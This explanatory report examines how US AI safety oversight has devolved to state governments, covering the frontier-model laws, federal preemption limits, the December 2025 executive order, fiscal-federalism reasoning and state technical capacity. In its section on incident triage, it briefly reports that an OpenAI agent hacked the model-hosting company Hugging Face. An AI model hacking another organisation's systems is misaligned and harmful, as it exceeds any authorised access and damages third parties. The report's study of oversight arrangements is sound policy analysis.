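# Devolving AI safety oversight to state governments with unequal technical capacity

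## What AI safety oversight is and how it reached the states

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety oversight is the public work of receiving reports of AI incidents and responding to them, issuing guidance on safe use, and enforcing safety duties on those who develop and use AI. In the United States, most binding duties come from state law. Congress has passed no general AI safety statute, but California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law governing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. State attorneys general also apply older consumer protection laws to AI products.

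Devolution is the movement of a public duty from national to state or local government. It can happen because the national government decides on it, withdraws its support, or does nothing. States that take on a duty by agreement often get standards and money with it, but they get neither when the duty falls to them through national inaction. The fifty states also differ widely in technical capacity, meaning the skilled people, access to evidence, tools, legal powers, money and continuity that a government needs to understand, test and act on AI systems.

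### The three duties

Incident response starts with a report. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to notify its Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, such as an injury or death caused by loss of control over a model. For the report to protect anyone, officials there have to understand it, judge whether the danger continues and who else needs to know, and act on it.

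Guidance takes fewer resources, and a state can issue it without a new statute. In April 2024, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell published an advisory on how her office interpreted the state's existing consumer protection, civil rights and data privacy laws as they apply to AI. The advisory created no new obligations for companies.

In a recent example of state enforcement, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026, according to *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI broke laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while it accelerated safety testing. Every state has such a law, so a state can bring this kind of case without an AI statute, but it needs people who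 can establish how OpenAI tested its products and whether the marketing matched.

### How a duty reaches a state

Under delegation, the most orderly route, a national law lets a state run a programme under national standards and review. In workplace safety, for example, a state may run its own inspectorate if the federal regulator finds it at least as effective as its own, and the federal government pays up to half the cost. AI has no federal safety programme for a state to administer, so no agency checks whether a state is fit to run one.

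A duty can also fall to a state when the federal government stops carrying it out or funding it. On 30 September 2025, for example, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ended its funding agreement for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which sends threat warnings to state and local governments and helps them handle attacks. The attacks continued, and states had to pay for that help themselves or do without it.

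Default is the remaining route. Congress passes no law, and states legislate under their own general powers because nobody else has.

Incident reporting for frontier models reached the states by default, since no federal agency had ever run a mandatory system for it. The closest precedent was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies training the largest models to tell the federal government about their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but part of it survives in state law. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the order inspired the computing thresholds that state bills use to define who must comply. By contrast, the cut in cybersecurity funding is better described as a federal withdrawal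 of practical help that a state might want during an AI-enabled cyberattack.

The federal government has withdrawn only some of its guidance on AI. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, removed its material on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and states were always responsible for advising on what their own laws require.

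Enforcement of the new frontier duties also fell to the states by default. The states could already enforce consumer protection law, a power their attorneys general have held for decades.

"Devolution" is a slightly inaccurate word for what happened with frontier models, because oversight of them was never fully national. There was no handover at which anyone could have asked whether the states were ready. The states also don't all want to do the job alone. In September 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). States can ask for a federal law and still want to keep their own powers, but the request is evidence against the idea that they took this work from a federal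 government that was doing it.

### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in September 2024 after heavy opposition from industry. The bill would have covered computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and would have required a way to shut a model down completely. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed the same pattern, which CSIS describes as modest rules close to what leading companies already do. Each law centers on a safety framework, a document in which the developer describes the severe harms its models could cause and what it does to prevent them.

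| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | State body in charge | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | January 2026 |
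| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General enforces | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, commission a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Attorney General enforces | January 2027 |

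In December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York has opened registration, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Deadlines for reporting incidents vary from 72 hours in New York to 15 days for most incidents in California.

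This approach has supporters on the right as well as the left. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three laws from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But publication leaves much of the work of judging a developer's safety measures to whoever reads the documents, so a state without qualified readers gains little from receiving them. The laws also focus narrowly on catastrophes, which current state bills generally define as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. CSIS finds that the European Union's rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any of the three laws.

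### What the federal centre does

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal government's main technical body for testing frontier models. It is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its staff evaluate what models can do and what the results mean for national security, sometimes before release. By June 2026 it had pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

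Companies can decline to take part in any of this without breaking the law, and CAISI issues no licences or fines. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying an order requiring developers to prove future models safe before release. The June order set up only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access.

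The federal government can restrict who uses a model when it treats the model as a security matter. On 12 June, it issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. No state has a comparable power. California's law gives the state a legal right to be told about incidents, which CAISI lacks, but it does not let the state test the model involved. A state official who receives a worrying incident report may therefore depend on federal evaluators, whom no statute requires to help.

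### What Washington may and may not order

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts can also infer preemption where federal rules fill a whole field, or where a company could not obey both federal and state rules. Federal law may set a minimum that states can exceed (a floor) or bar them from setting stricter rules (a ceiling). A federal agency can also preempt state law, but only within the authority Congress has given it. A president's order to federal officials does not by itself displace a state statute.

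But Congress cannot order a state to run a federal programme. The Supreme Court developed this rule against "commandeering" in three decisions. In *New York v. United States* (1992), it struck down a provision that made states either regulate low-level radioactive waste as Congress directed or take ownership of it. *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to protect state and local officers, whom Congress had required to run background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, and held that Congress also cannot forbid a state legislature to pass a law.

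The Court's main practical argument is that if Congress could make state officials carry out its policy, voters would blame the state for costs and failures that Congress had caused. Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Printz*, replied that an emergency such as an epidemic or a terrorist threat may call for a national response before federal staff are available to provide it. His point has some force for AI incidents, which can cross state lines within hours. The majority did not decide whether Congress may require states merely to supply information to the federal government, so a federal law requiring state agencies to forward incident reports might be constitutional even though a law requiring them to investigate would not be.

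*Murphy* also limits how Congress can write a preemption clause. A valid clause has to regulate private parties, for example by giving developers a right to operate free of certain state duties. A bare command that states pass no AI laws would look much like the betting law. (Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 and dropped it, so no court has had to rule on one.)

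If Congress wants states to do this work, or to stop doing it, its remaining tools are mainly money and bargaining. It can attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clear, relate to the purpose of the money and are not coercive. It can also use conditional preemption, which lets each state choose between regulating to a federal standard and leaving regulation to a federal agency. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement for strip mining in 1981. For AI, the choice would mean little at present, because no federal agency has the powers or staff to take over from a state that declined. Congress can also stay silent, as it has so far.

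### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The text, which the White House published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of "50 different regulatory regimes" and calls for a single, minimally burdensome national standard. Until Congress supplies one, it directs federal agencies to put pressure on state laws in several ways:

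- The attorney general must create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list lose access to certain federal broadband money, and agencies must consider similar conditions on their other discretionary grants.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.

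The order's disclosure provisions are the most relevant to the three frontier laws, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, which mostly require reporting. These provisions direct Commerce to identify state laws that compel developers to report information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The order also directs White House advisers to draft a preemption bill that would leave alone state laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

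The task force came first. The Justice Department set it up on 9 January and was the only agency to meet its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. The order allows the task force to argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is "otherwise unlawful". The Institute for Law & AI read that last phrase as covering any other theory the department can devise. Neither named theory is easy to argue. There is little federal AI regulation for a state law to conflict with, and in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected an interstate commerce challenge to California's pork rules, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

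The Justice Department used neither in its best-known case. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and on 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit. It argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting measures that promote diversity. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. It is uncertain whether the task force was behind the move. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force.

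No court ruled on the argument. On 14 May Colorado's governor signed a replacement law centered on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said it removed many of the original law's safety and testing requirements. The suit may have sped up the change, but efforts to amend the law were already under way when xAI filed. The equal protection argument would also be hard to use against SB 53 and similar laws, which do not address discrimination.

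The department intervened again in August, backing xAI in a suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes a filing in which the department cites the executive order and objects that Minnesota's definition of intimate body parts is broader than the federal one. The ban had passed both chambers almost unanimously and took effect on 1 August despite the suit. In November the department created another task force, this one to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The new task force adds federal enforcement against misuse but gives frontier developers no new safety duties.

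The other agencies moved slowly. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found that three steps due on 11 March were still undelivered on 24 April. The Commerce list was still unpublished in June, and Broadband Breakfast's 29 November article *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) does not include it among the federal moves it covers. The delay holds up other parts of the order, because the communications commission's deadline runs from the list's publication. The FTC voted on 1 July to seek comment on a statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and the statement was still a proposal at the end of November. Congress has not acted on the legislative framework that the White House sent it in March. A narrower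 bipartisan bill is pending, and Democrats take control of the House in January.

The funding threat concerns about $21 billion left over in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections in places without adequate service. Guidance on which states might be ineligible was due in March, but the agency in charge postponed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding, State AI* (2026). In September the agency directed some of the money to homes and businesses still without service and put off guidance on other uses until it knew what that would cost. Under the timetable in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026), these steps could take up to 277 days, running into June 2027. On 30 September states were still waiting, according to Keith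 (2026) in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. Without a list or an eligibility rule, the government had no published basis for refusing a state its share over an AI law.

A dispute over a different condition in the same programme suggests how such a threat could work. California had until 1 November to accept a $1.42 billion broadband grant on terms that would stop it enforcing state internet regulations for 14 years (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). The state took the money but disputed the terms, saying it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Under the executive order, a state that already has a disfavoured AI law could similarly keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the money lasts.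 The law would stay on the books, and companies might go on filing reports, but the attorney general could not act against a company that stopped.

So far the order has not deterred the states that matter most for frontier models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the same month as the order. ABC News's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported that by June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July.

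## Deciding which duties a state should take on

A state that goes on legislating still has to choose which parts of AI oversight to do itself. In the field of fiscal federalism, economists study which level of government should provide a public service and who should pay for it. Their work suggests four questions. How much do needs and preferences differ between states? How much of the harm crosses state borders? How large is the fixed cost of expertise, which a government pays however few cases it handles? And do officials close to the problem know things that national officials would struggle to find out?

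Useful local knowledge and large differences between states favour state control. High fixed costs and spillovers (harms or benefits to people in other states) favour national control. These factors can favour state control for one task and national control for another under the same statute, so it makes more sense to weigh them for each task than for AI regulation as a whole.

### Oates's decentralization theorem

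The economist Wallace Oates gave the standard argument for state control in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. His decentralization theorem applies to a public service that affects only the people in the jurisdiction providing it and that a national government could not provide more cheaply. For such a service, people are usually better off, and never worse off, when each jurisdiction provides the efficient amount for its own residents than when all jurisdictions provide the same amount.

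If every state wants the same amount, separate decisions produce the same result as a uniform rule. If they want different amounts, a uniform rule gives at least some of them the wrong one. Most of the argument is therefore about the theorem's assumptions, which are that there are no spillovers, that central provision brings no savings, that each state will choose and deliver the efficient amount, and that a national government would treat every place alike.

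Besley and Coate, in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, point out that a benevolent national government could provide different levels of public goods in different districts. The usual disadvantages of centralisation would then disappear, and the case for state control would have to rest on politics. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gives two reasons why national governments seldom vary provision in this way. They don't know what people in each place want or what it would cost, and political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give one area more than another.

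Some evidence supports the information argument. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes a Bolivian reform that gave localities larger grants and more control over how to invest them, after which investment matched local demand better. A similar change followed in Norway when it relaxed its rules on how local governments had to divide their grants. But both reforms concerned ordinary public spending, where residents can often see what they lack, while few residents of any state can tell whether a developer tested its model properly.

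It is also unclear how much states differ in what they want from AI oversight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% were worried about generative AI, 17% were pessimistic, 27% were optimistic and 11% were excited. State control does not settle this disagreement, because it exists within a single state. On catastrophic risk, the differences between states are probably small. The California, New York and Illinois laws have much the same core, and people in one state are unlikely to want a much higher chance of a mass-casualty event than people in another. Preferences about AI in hiring or policing may well vary more.

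### A worked example

Suppose a single number measures how strict AI oversight is. The strictness a state's residents want, *a*, is 4 in State A and 8 in State B. Each extra unit of strictness in either state also benefits people outside it by an amount *e*, which the state ignores when it chooses. The best level in each state for the country as a whole is therefore *a* + *e*. The loss in each state is half the squared distance between its actual strictness and *a* + *e*, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

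If a national government can set only a single rule, its best choice is 6 + *e*. That misses the right level by 2 in each state, so each loses ½ × 2² = 2, for a total of 4. If the states choose for themselves, each picks its own *a* and misses by *e*, so each loses ½*e*², for a total of *e*². Separate rules are therefore better as long as *e* is below 2, which is also the standard deviation of the two states' preferences. With any number of states, separate rules are better if the spillover is smaller than the standard deviation of the states' preferences.

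The table sets *e* at 1, so the right levels are 5 in State A and 9 in State B.

| Arrangement | Strictness in A | Strictness in B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national rule | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Separate state rules | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Separate rules, but A delivers half of what it enacts | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Separate rules, but B delivers half of what it enacts | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Separate rules above a federal floor of 5 | 5 | 8 | 0.5 |
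| No rule in either state | 0 | 0 | 53 |

State control wins easily, by 1 to 4, if both states carry out their own laws. It loses if State A has too few staff to enforce more than half of what it enacts. State A must enforce about 59% of its rule for state control to remain the better choice. The comparison assumes that federal officials would carry out the national rule in full, which is optimistic because the federal AI regulator doesn't exist yet. Even so, it shows that the theorem depends heavily on enforcement, since a state that knows exactly what its residents want can still serve them worse than a clumsy national rule would if it can't carry out its own laws.

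A federal floor of 5 beats both pure arrangements because it lifts State A to the right level and leaves State B free to go further. But Congress would have to choose the number well, since a floor of 7 would lose 2.5, which is worse than no floor. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the textbook remedy for spillovers is a matching grant, in which the national government adds to a state's spending at a rate that rises with the benefit to outsiders. In the example, a subsidy of *e* for each unit of strictness would lead both states to choose the right level without Congress needing to know what either wants.

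All the national options in the example require Congress to act. If neither Congress nor the states act, the loss is 53. Someone who wants to remove state AI laws because of spillovers therefore has to say what national rule would replace them. Without a national rule, spillovers make state action more valuable because outsiders benefit too. Each extra unit of *e* adds 12 to the advantage of separate rules over no rules. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* reaches a related result in a formal model. Larger spillovers can strengthen the case for decentralisation where states left to themselves spend more than the national government would.

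The example also assumes that each state's rule applies only within its borders. A frontier developer normally offers the same model nationwide and may find it easiest to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. If both states in the example end up at 8, the loss is 5, mostly because State A gets more regulation than it wants. That loss is a fair argument for a national rule, but how strong an argument depends on what the rule requires. A developer that has already written a safety framework for one state can publish it for the other forty-nine at little extra cost.

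### States as places of experiment

Nobody yet knows which AI safety rules work best, and different state laws are one way to find out. The British writer James Bryce observed in 1888 that a federation can try policies that would be too risky to impose on a large country all at once. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, gives the example of emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. State-level schemes in the 1970s and 1980s showed that trading was feasible and revealed some of its problems. Oates doubts that the United States would have adopted its national market in sulphur permits in 1990 without these state schemes.

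CSIS sees the states as testing grounds for frontier AI policy and argues that Congress should learn from them. So far, however, the experiments mostly show which bills can pass. Early versions of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation of models, and so did SB 53 at one stage, but legislators removed the requirement from both bills. California now asks developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

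Comparing Illinois, which requires audits, with California and New York will not provide an unaudited group, because a developer covered by all three laws will be audited for Illinois and sell the same models in the other two states. States may still learn what the audits cost and whether they find problems that the developer had missed.

Someone also has to collect and publish the results. Other states would get most of the benefit of a careful evaluation, so no single state has a strong reason to pay for one. Oates makes the same argument about environmental research, and therefore assigns both the research and the sharing of its findings to the national government.

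Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object on democratic grounds to devolving oversight to states. They argue that Americans have come to treat a patchwork of state laws as proof of democratic legitimacy, while agencies adopt systems for allocating benefits or housing without legislative approval and without giving people any real way to refuse. That is a good reason not to count state laws as consent, but it doesn't favour federal control, since Mei and Broyde would let local bodies, including tribal governments and tenant councils, authorise or reject such systems.

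### Harm that crosses borders: evidence from rivers

River pollution can help measure how far states neglect harm to their neighbours. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets standards, but it can authorise a state to issue and enforce the permits that limit what factories and sewage works discharge. States took over this work at different times, which allowed Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, to test whether authorised states let more pollution flow across their borders.

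She used readings from 501 monitoring stations between 1973 and 1995 and combined five common pollutants into an index of water quality. Her main method in effect compared each station with itself before and after the state upstream took over permitting. This removed the effect of permanent differences between places, such as a large city on the riverbank, that had distorted the results of earlier studies. She also adjusted for changes in income, land use and river flow.

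Water quality was 4% lower at stations downstream of a state that ran its own permit program. Where a river formed the border between two states, it was about 6% lower if at least one of them ran its own program. Taking over the program had no clear effect on water quality within the state itself. Sigman put the environmental cost to downstream households at $17 million in 1983, using a survey of what people would pay for cleaner rivers. Another study, which she cites for comparison, valued the benefits of the whole Clean Water Act at $11 billion a year.

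These results are somewhat fragile. The downstream effect shrinks to 2% and loses statistical significance when Sigman uses annual averages instead of summer ones. The effect on border rivers weakens when she counts stations as upstream or downstream only if they are within 50 miles of a state line. Without the station-by-station comparison, which she has good reasons to prefer, she finds no evidence that devolved permitting did harm. The $17 million figure leaves out whatever downstream states spent on extra pollution control.

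Sigman doesn't conclude that the EPA should take the work back, since the harm to neighbouring states was small enough that the benefits of state flexibility might outweigh it. States were able to free ride (leave neighbours to bear the harm from their choices) even under federal standards, because they controlled permits and inspections. Federal minimum standards for AI could fail in the same way if Congress left enforcement to states that bear little of the harm.

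The 4% figure itself doesn't apply to AI. River pollution weakens as it travels, but a model available online is equally capable in every state. Overseeing frontier models is closer to what Oates calls a pure public good for the nation, such as protecting the ozone layer, where a unit of pollution does the same damage wherever it is emitted. He thinks the national government should set the standards for such problems.

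However, a state can do more about risks from AI developed in another state than about river pollution from upstream. Tennessee could complain and sue over permits for a paper mill just upstream in North Carolina, but it could not write the permits. New York can impose duties directly on a California developer that does business in New York, and if the developer improves its safety measures to comply, its model will probably become safer for everyone else too.

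### The fixed cost of expertise

A team that can test a frontier model costs roughly the same whether it serves one state or fifty. In the worked example, suppose that any government writing its own rule must also pay a fixed cost *F* for expertise, measured in the same units as the losses. The total of losses and expertise is 1 + 2*F* under separate rules and 4 + *F* under a national rule, so the national rule is better once *F* exceeds 3. With fifty states, half like A and half like B, that threshold falls to about 1.5, because separate rules require paying for expertise fifty times instead of once.

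High fixed costs don't always favour a national rule, though. Oates describes a study of federal limits on radioactive contaminants in drinking water, a local service with almost no spillovers. Treatment is far cheaper per household in large systems. A uniform standard left households in the smallest systems worse off by $650 or more a year, even though the study valued each avoided cancer case at $10 million. Only the largest category of systems gained. A small state could similarly decide to spend its money on something other than testing frontier models, but it would still need test results from somewhere, because its residents use the same models as everyone else.

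Oates is not fully convinced by the objection that only a large central agency can assemble enough experts. States had become much more capable by the time he wrote, and a national agency could give them information and guidance. This is a reasonable answer for pollution, where the EPA had a large research programme, but it is weaker for AI because CAISI's help to states and its access to models are both voluntary.

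### How the European Union divides the work

The European Union's AI Act applies one law across 27 countries with very different administrations. It leaves oversight of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

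National authorities supervise most other AI systems. Each country must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems. The market surveillance authority also acts as the country's single point of contact (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

This division fits the four tests quite well. A general-purpose model is the same in Portugal as in Poland, so 27 national teams of evaluators would repeat one another's work. A hiring tool is easier to inspect where an employer uses it, by people who speak the language and know the local labour market.

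Neither level was well prepared. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers began. If every American state built a unit of that size, they would need 1,800 people in total. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

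The national authorities were further behind. Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name them, but more than ten months later, nine had named both kinds of authority, twelve had named one or had plans under way, and six had named neither, according to a tally by the website artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026). B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor on 6 August 2026. The Act already required chatbots to tell users that they were talking to AI, but Danes had no national authority to complain to if a chatbot didn't.

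The delay may have done less damage than one would expect from these numbers. The rules for high-risk systems, which will create much of the national authorities' work, had not begun to apply by April 2026, and a proposed amendment called the AI Omnibus would postpone them further, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). But naming an authority doesn't give it staff, so the nine countries that met both requirements were not necessarily ready either.

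The European Commission can start legal proceedings against an EU country that fails to name a market surveillance authority, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. Nobody can do the same to an American state, because no federal law requires states to name one.

### Placing four tasks

Model testing belongs with the federal government. The results are the same in every state, few people can do the work, and CAISI already does some of it. Congress would need to require CAISI to share what it finds with state officials, at least where a model poses an immediate danger.

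If Congress doesn't pay for a testing body, several states could fund one jointly. The record of such arrangements is mixed. Oates describes a commission for the Delaware River, created in 1961, whose four member states kept putting their own interests first. Northeastern states later had more success with a shared market in permits for smog-forming emissions. Members of a joint AI body might agree more easily, since they would all want the same test results, but the body would need a legal right of access to the models.

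Incident triage, which means deciding how serious a report is and who must act on it, also works best at the national level. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Stan noted. OpenAI is based in California and Hugging Face in New York, so officials in either state might have seen only part of the problem. Serious incidents are also rare, so a pattern may show up only when one office reads all the reports.

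A national office should pass incident reports on quickly to the states and to whichever regulators can act. Bommasani and colleagues argue that existing regulators could address many of the risks found in these reports without new powers over AI. State emergency services should still handle the local response, because they know the hospitals and utilities in their area. Until a national office exists, California has to do much of the triage, since it already receives the reports.

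States should handle consumer complaints. Their attorneys general already have the legal powers, and recording that a chatbot misled someone about a refund takes little technical skill. Residents of different states may also disagree about which sales practices are acceptable. A harder case may need experts that one office can't afford, but attorneys general can share the work, as eight of them did in their coordinated suits against OpenAI. They should also pool their complaint records, because a fault that produces only two complaints in each state is easy to miss in one state's records.

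A state should also oversee the AI its own agencies use. If a welfare agency uses an algorithm to decide who gets benefits, nearly all of the harm from a bad decision falls on that state's residents, who can vote out the officials responsible. The state also controls the contract and holds the records. The reviewer should be independent of the agency that uses the system. Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor, a separate body, oversees the AI used by EU institutions and can fine them. Because many states buy software from the same vendors, one technical test of a product could serve all of them, while each state checks how its own agencies use it.

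## Measuring whether a state can do the work

In the worked example, separate state rules were the better choice only if State A enforced at least about 59% of what it had enacted. No state publishes the share of its AI rules that it enforces, so anyone deciding whether a state can handle consumer complaints, incident reports or the AI in its own agencies has to rely on indirect signs. The easiest to find are the number of AI bills in the legislature and the amount of AI in government offices, but neither is a good indication of whether the state could investigate a developer.

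### Passing laws, using AI and overseeing developers

Most published data on state capacity concern passing AI laws or using AI in state offices. Passing a law requires legislators with the time and political will to write it, and using AI requires officials who can choose a product and keep it secure. Overseeing a developer requires people who can read a safety framework critically, obtain the test results behind it and notice what the company left out.

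*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution think tank, covers 385 AI bills, with at least one from every state. The researchers looked for combinations of conditions associated with many or few bills. States with younger populations and Democratic-leaning voters introduced many, as did states with high incomes and Democratic governors. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington fit both descriptions. States with Republican-leaning voters introduced fewer, as did states with older populations and either low incomes or a Republican governor.

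Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and institutions to act, while others don't want to. A grant for technical staff might therefore help a poor state that wants to regulate AI, but it probably won't persuade a rich state whose legislature objects to regulation.

The study is a better guide to which states will try to regulate than to which would do it well. It counts all bills introduced, including those that died, and uses income as a proxy for a government's abilities. Virginia is among the more active states in the study, but its attorney general had no staff dedicated to emerging technology in late 2025.

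Legislative professionalism, which political scientists judge by legislators' pay, staff and days in session, is also a limited measure of whether a state can oversee AI companies. A well-staffed legislature may write a clearer law, but it won't investigate companies itself. Having a state AI officer is weak evidence of oversight too, because the job is usually to help agencies adopt AI.

### Signs of capacity and how they mislead

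An assessor can look for a sign of each of the six parts of technical capacity, but most of these signs show only that a part exists, not whether it works.

| Part of capacity | What to check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Technologists who work on investigations | A funded post may be vacant, and an office with no technologist may have a university expert on call |
| Access to evidence | Records or test results the state obtained from an AI company in the past year | A company can send thousands of pages that don't answer the question |
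| Tools | Whether staff can reproduce a reported failure | Tests on a public chatbot may miss problems in a model the company uses internally |
| Legal powers | Power to demand documents, compel testimony and seek penalties | Exceptions elsewhere in the law can block a case |
| Money | A recurring budget for this work | A one-off grant looks the same in its first year |
| Continuity | A second person who can do each essential job | The deputy may never have tried |

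A state's legal powers are the easiest part of its capacity to overrate. State attorneys general can generally demand documents and compel testimony before they sue, according to the law firm Benesch. But Virginia's attorney general told the state's technology commission, JCOTS, about several obstacles to enforcement, which the commission published in *Government Organizational Structure* (2025). Virginia's privacy law gives a company 30 days to fix a violation, and if it does, the state can't sue. Courts often dismiss cases early under Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Technology companies' terms of service often require disputes to go to courts in places such as California.

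### What state security chiefs report

All fifty states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands answered a survey on cybersecurity, which calls for some of the same skills as AI oversight. Starting in late October 2025, the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) and the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed chief information security officers, the officials who protect state data and systems.

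In the *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study*, only 22% of state security chiefs were extremely or very confident that their state's information was safe from cyberthreats, down from 48% in 2022. The share who were not very confident rose from 13% to 20% over the same period.

Deloitte's press release, *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026), gives the 2026 figure as 26%, but the study's text and chart both give 22%, so that is the figure to use. The 26% may have been copied by mistake from a neighbouring chart, where it is the share of security chiefs who were at least somewhat confident about local governments and public universities.

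The security chiefs were much more worried about those local bodies than about their own systems. In 2026, 63% had little or no confidence that information held by local governments and public universities was safe, up from 35% in 2022. Funding may be part of the reason. In a separate survey of state chief information officers, 65% had budgeted money to protect critical infrastructure run by state agencies, but only 31% had budgeted any for local governments and special districts, according to StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026). Some small water facilities have only four or five employees, possibly none trained in cybersecurity. An assessor who looks only at state agencies would miss this weakness.

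Eight states also cut their cybersecurity budgets, three of them by more than 5%, whereas no state had reported a cut in 2024. The share of states with increases of 6% or more fell from 40% to 22%. These figures are rough because states often include cybersecurity spending in wider technology budgets.

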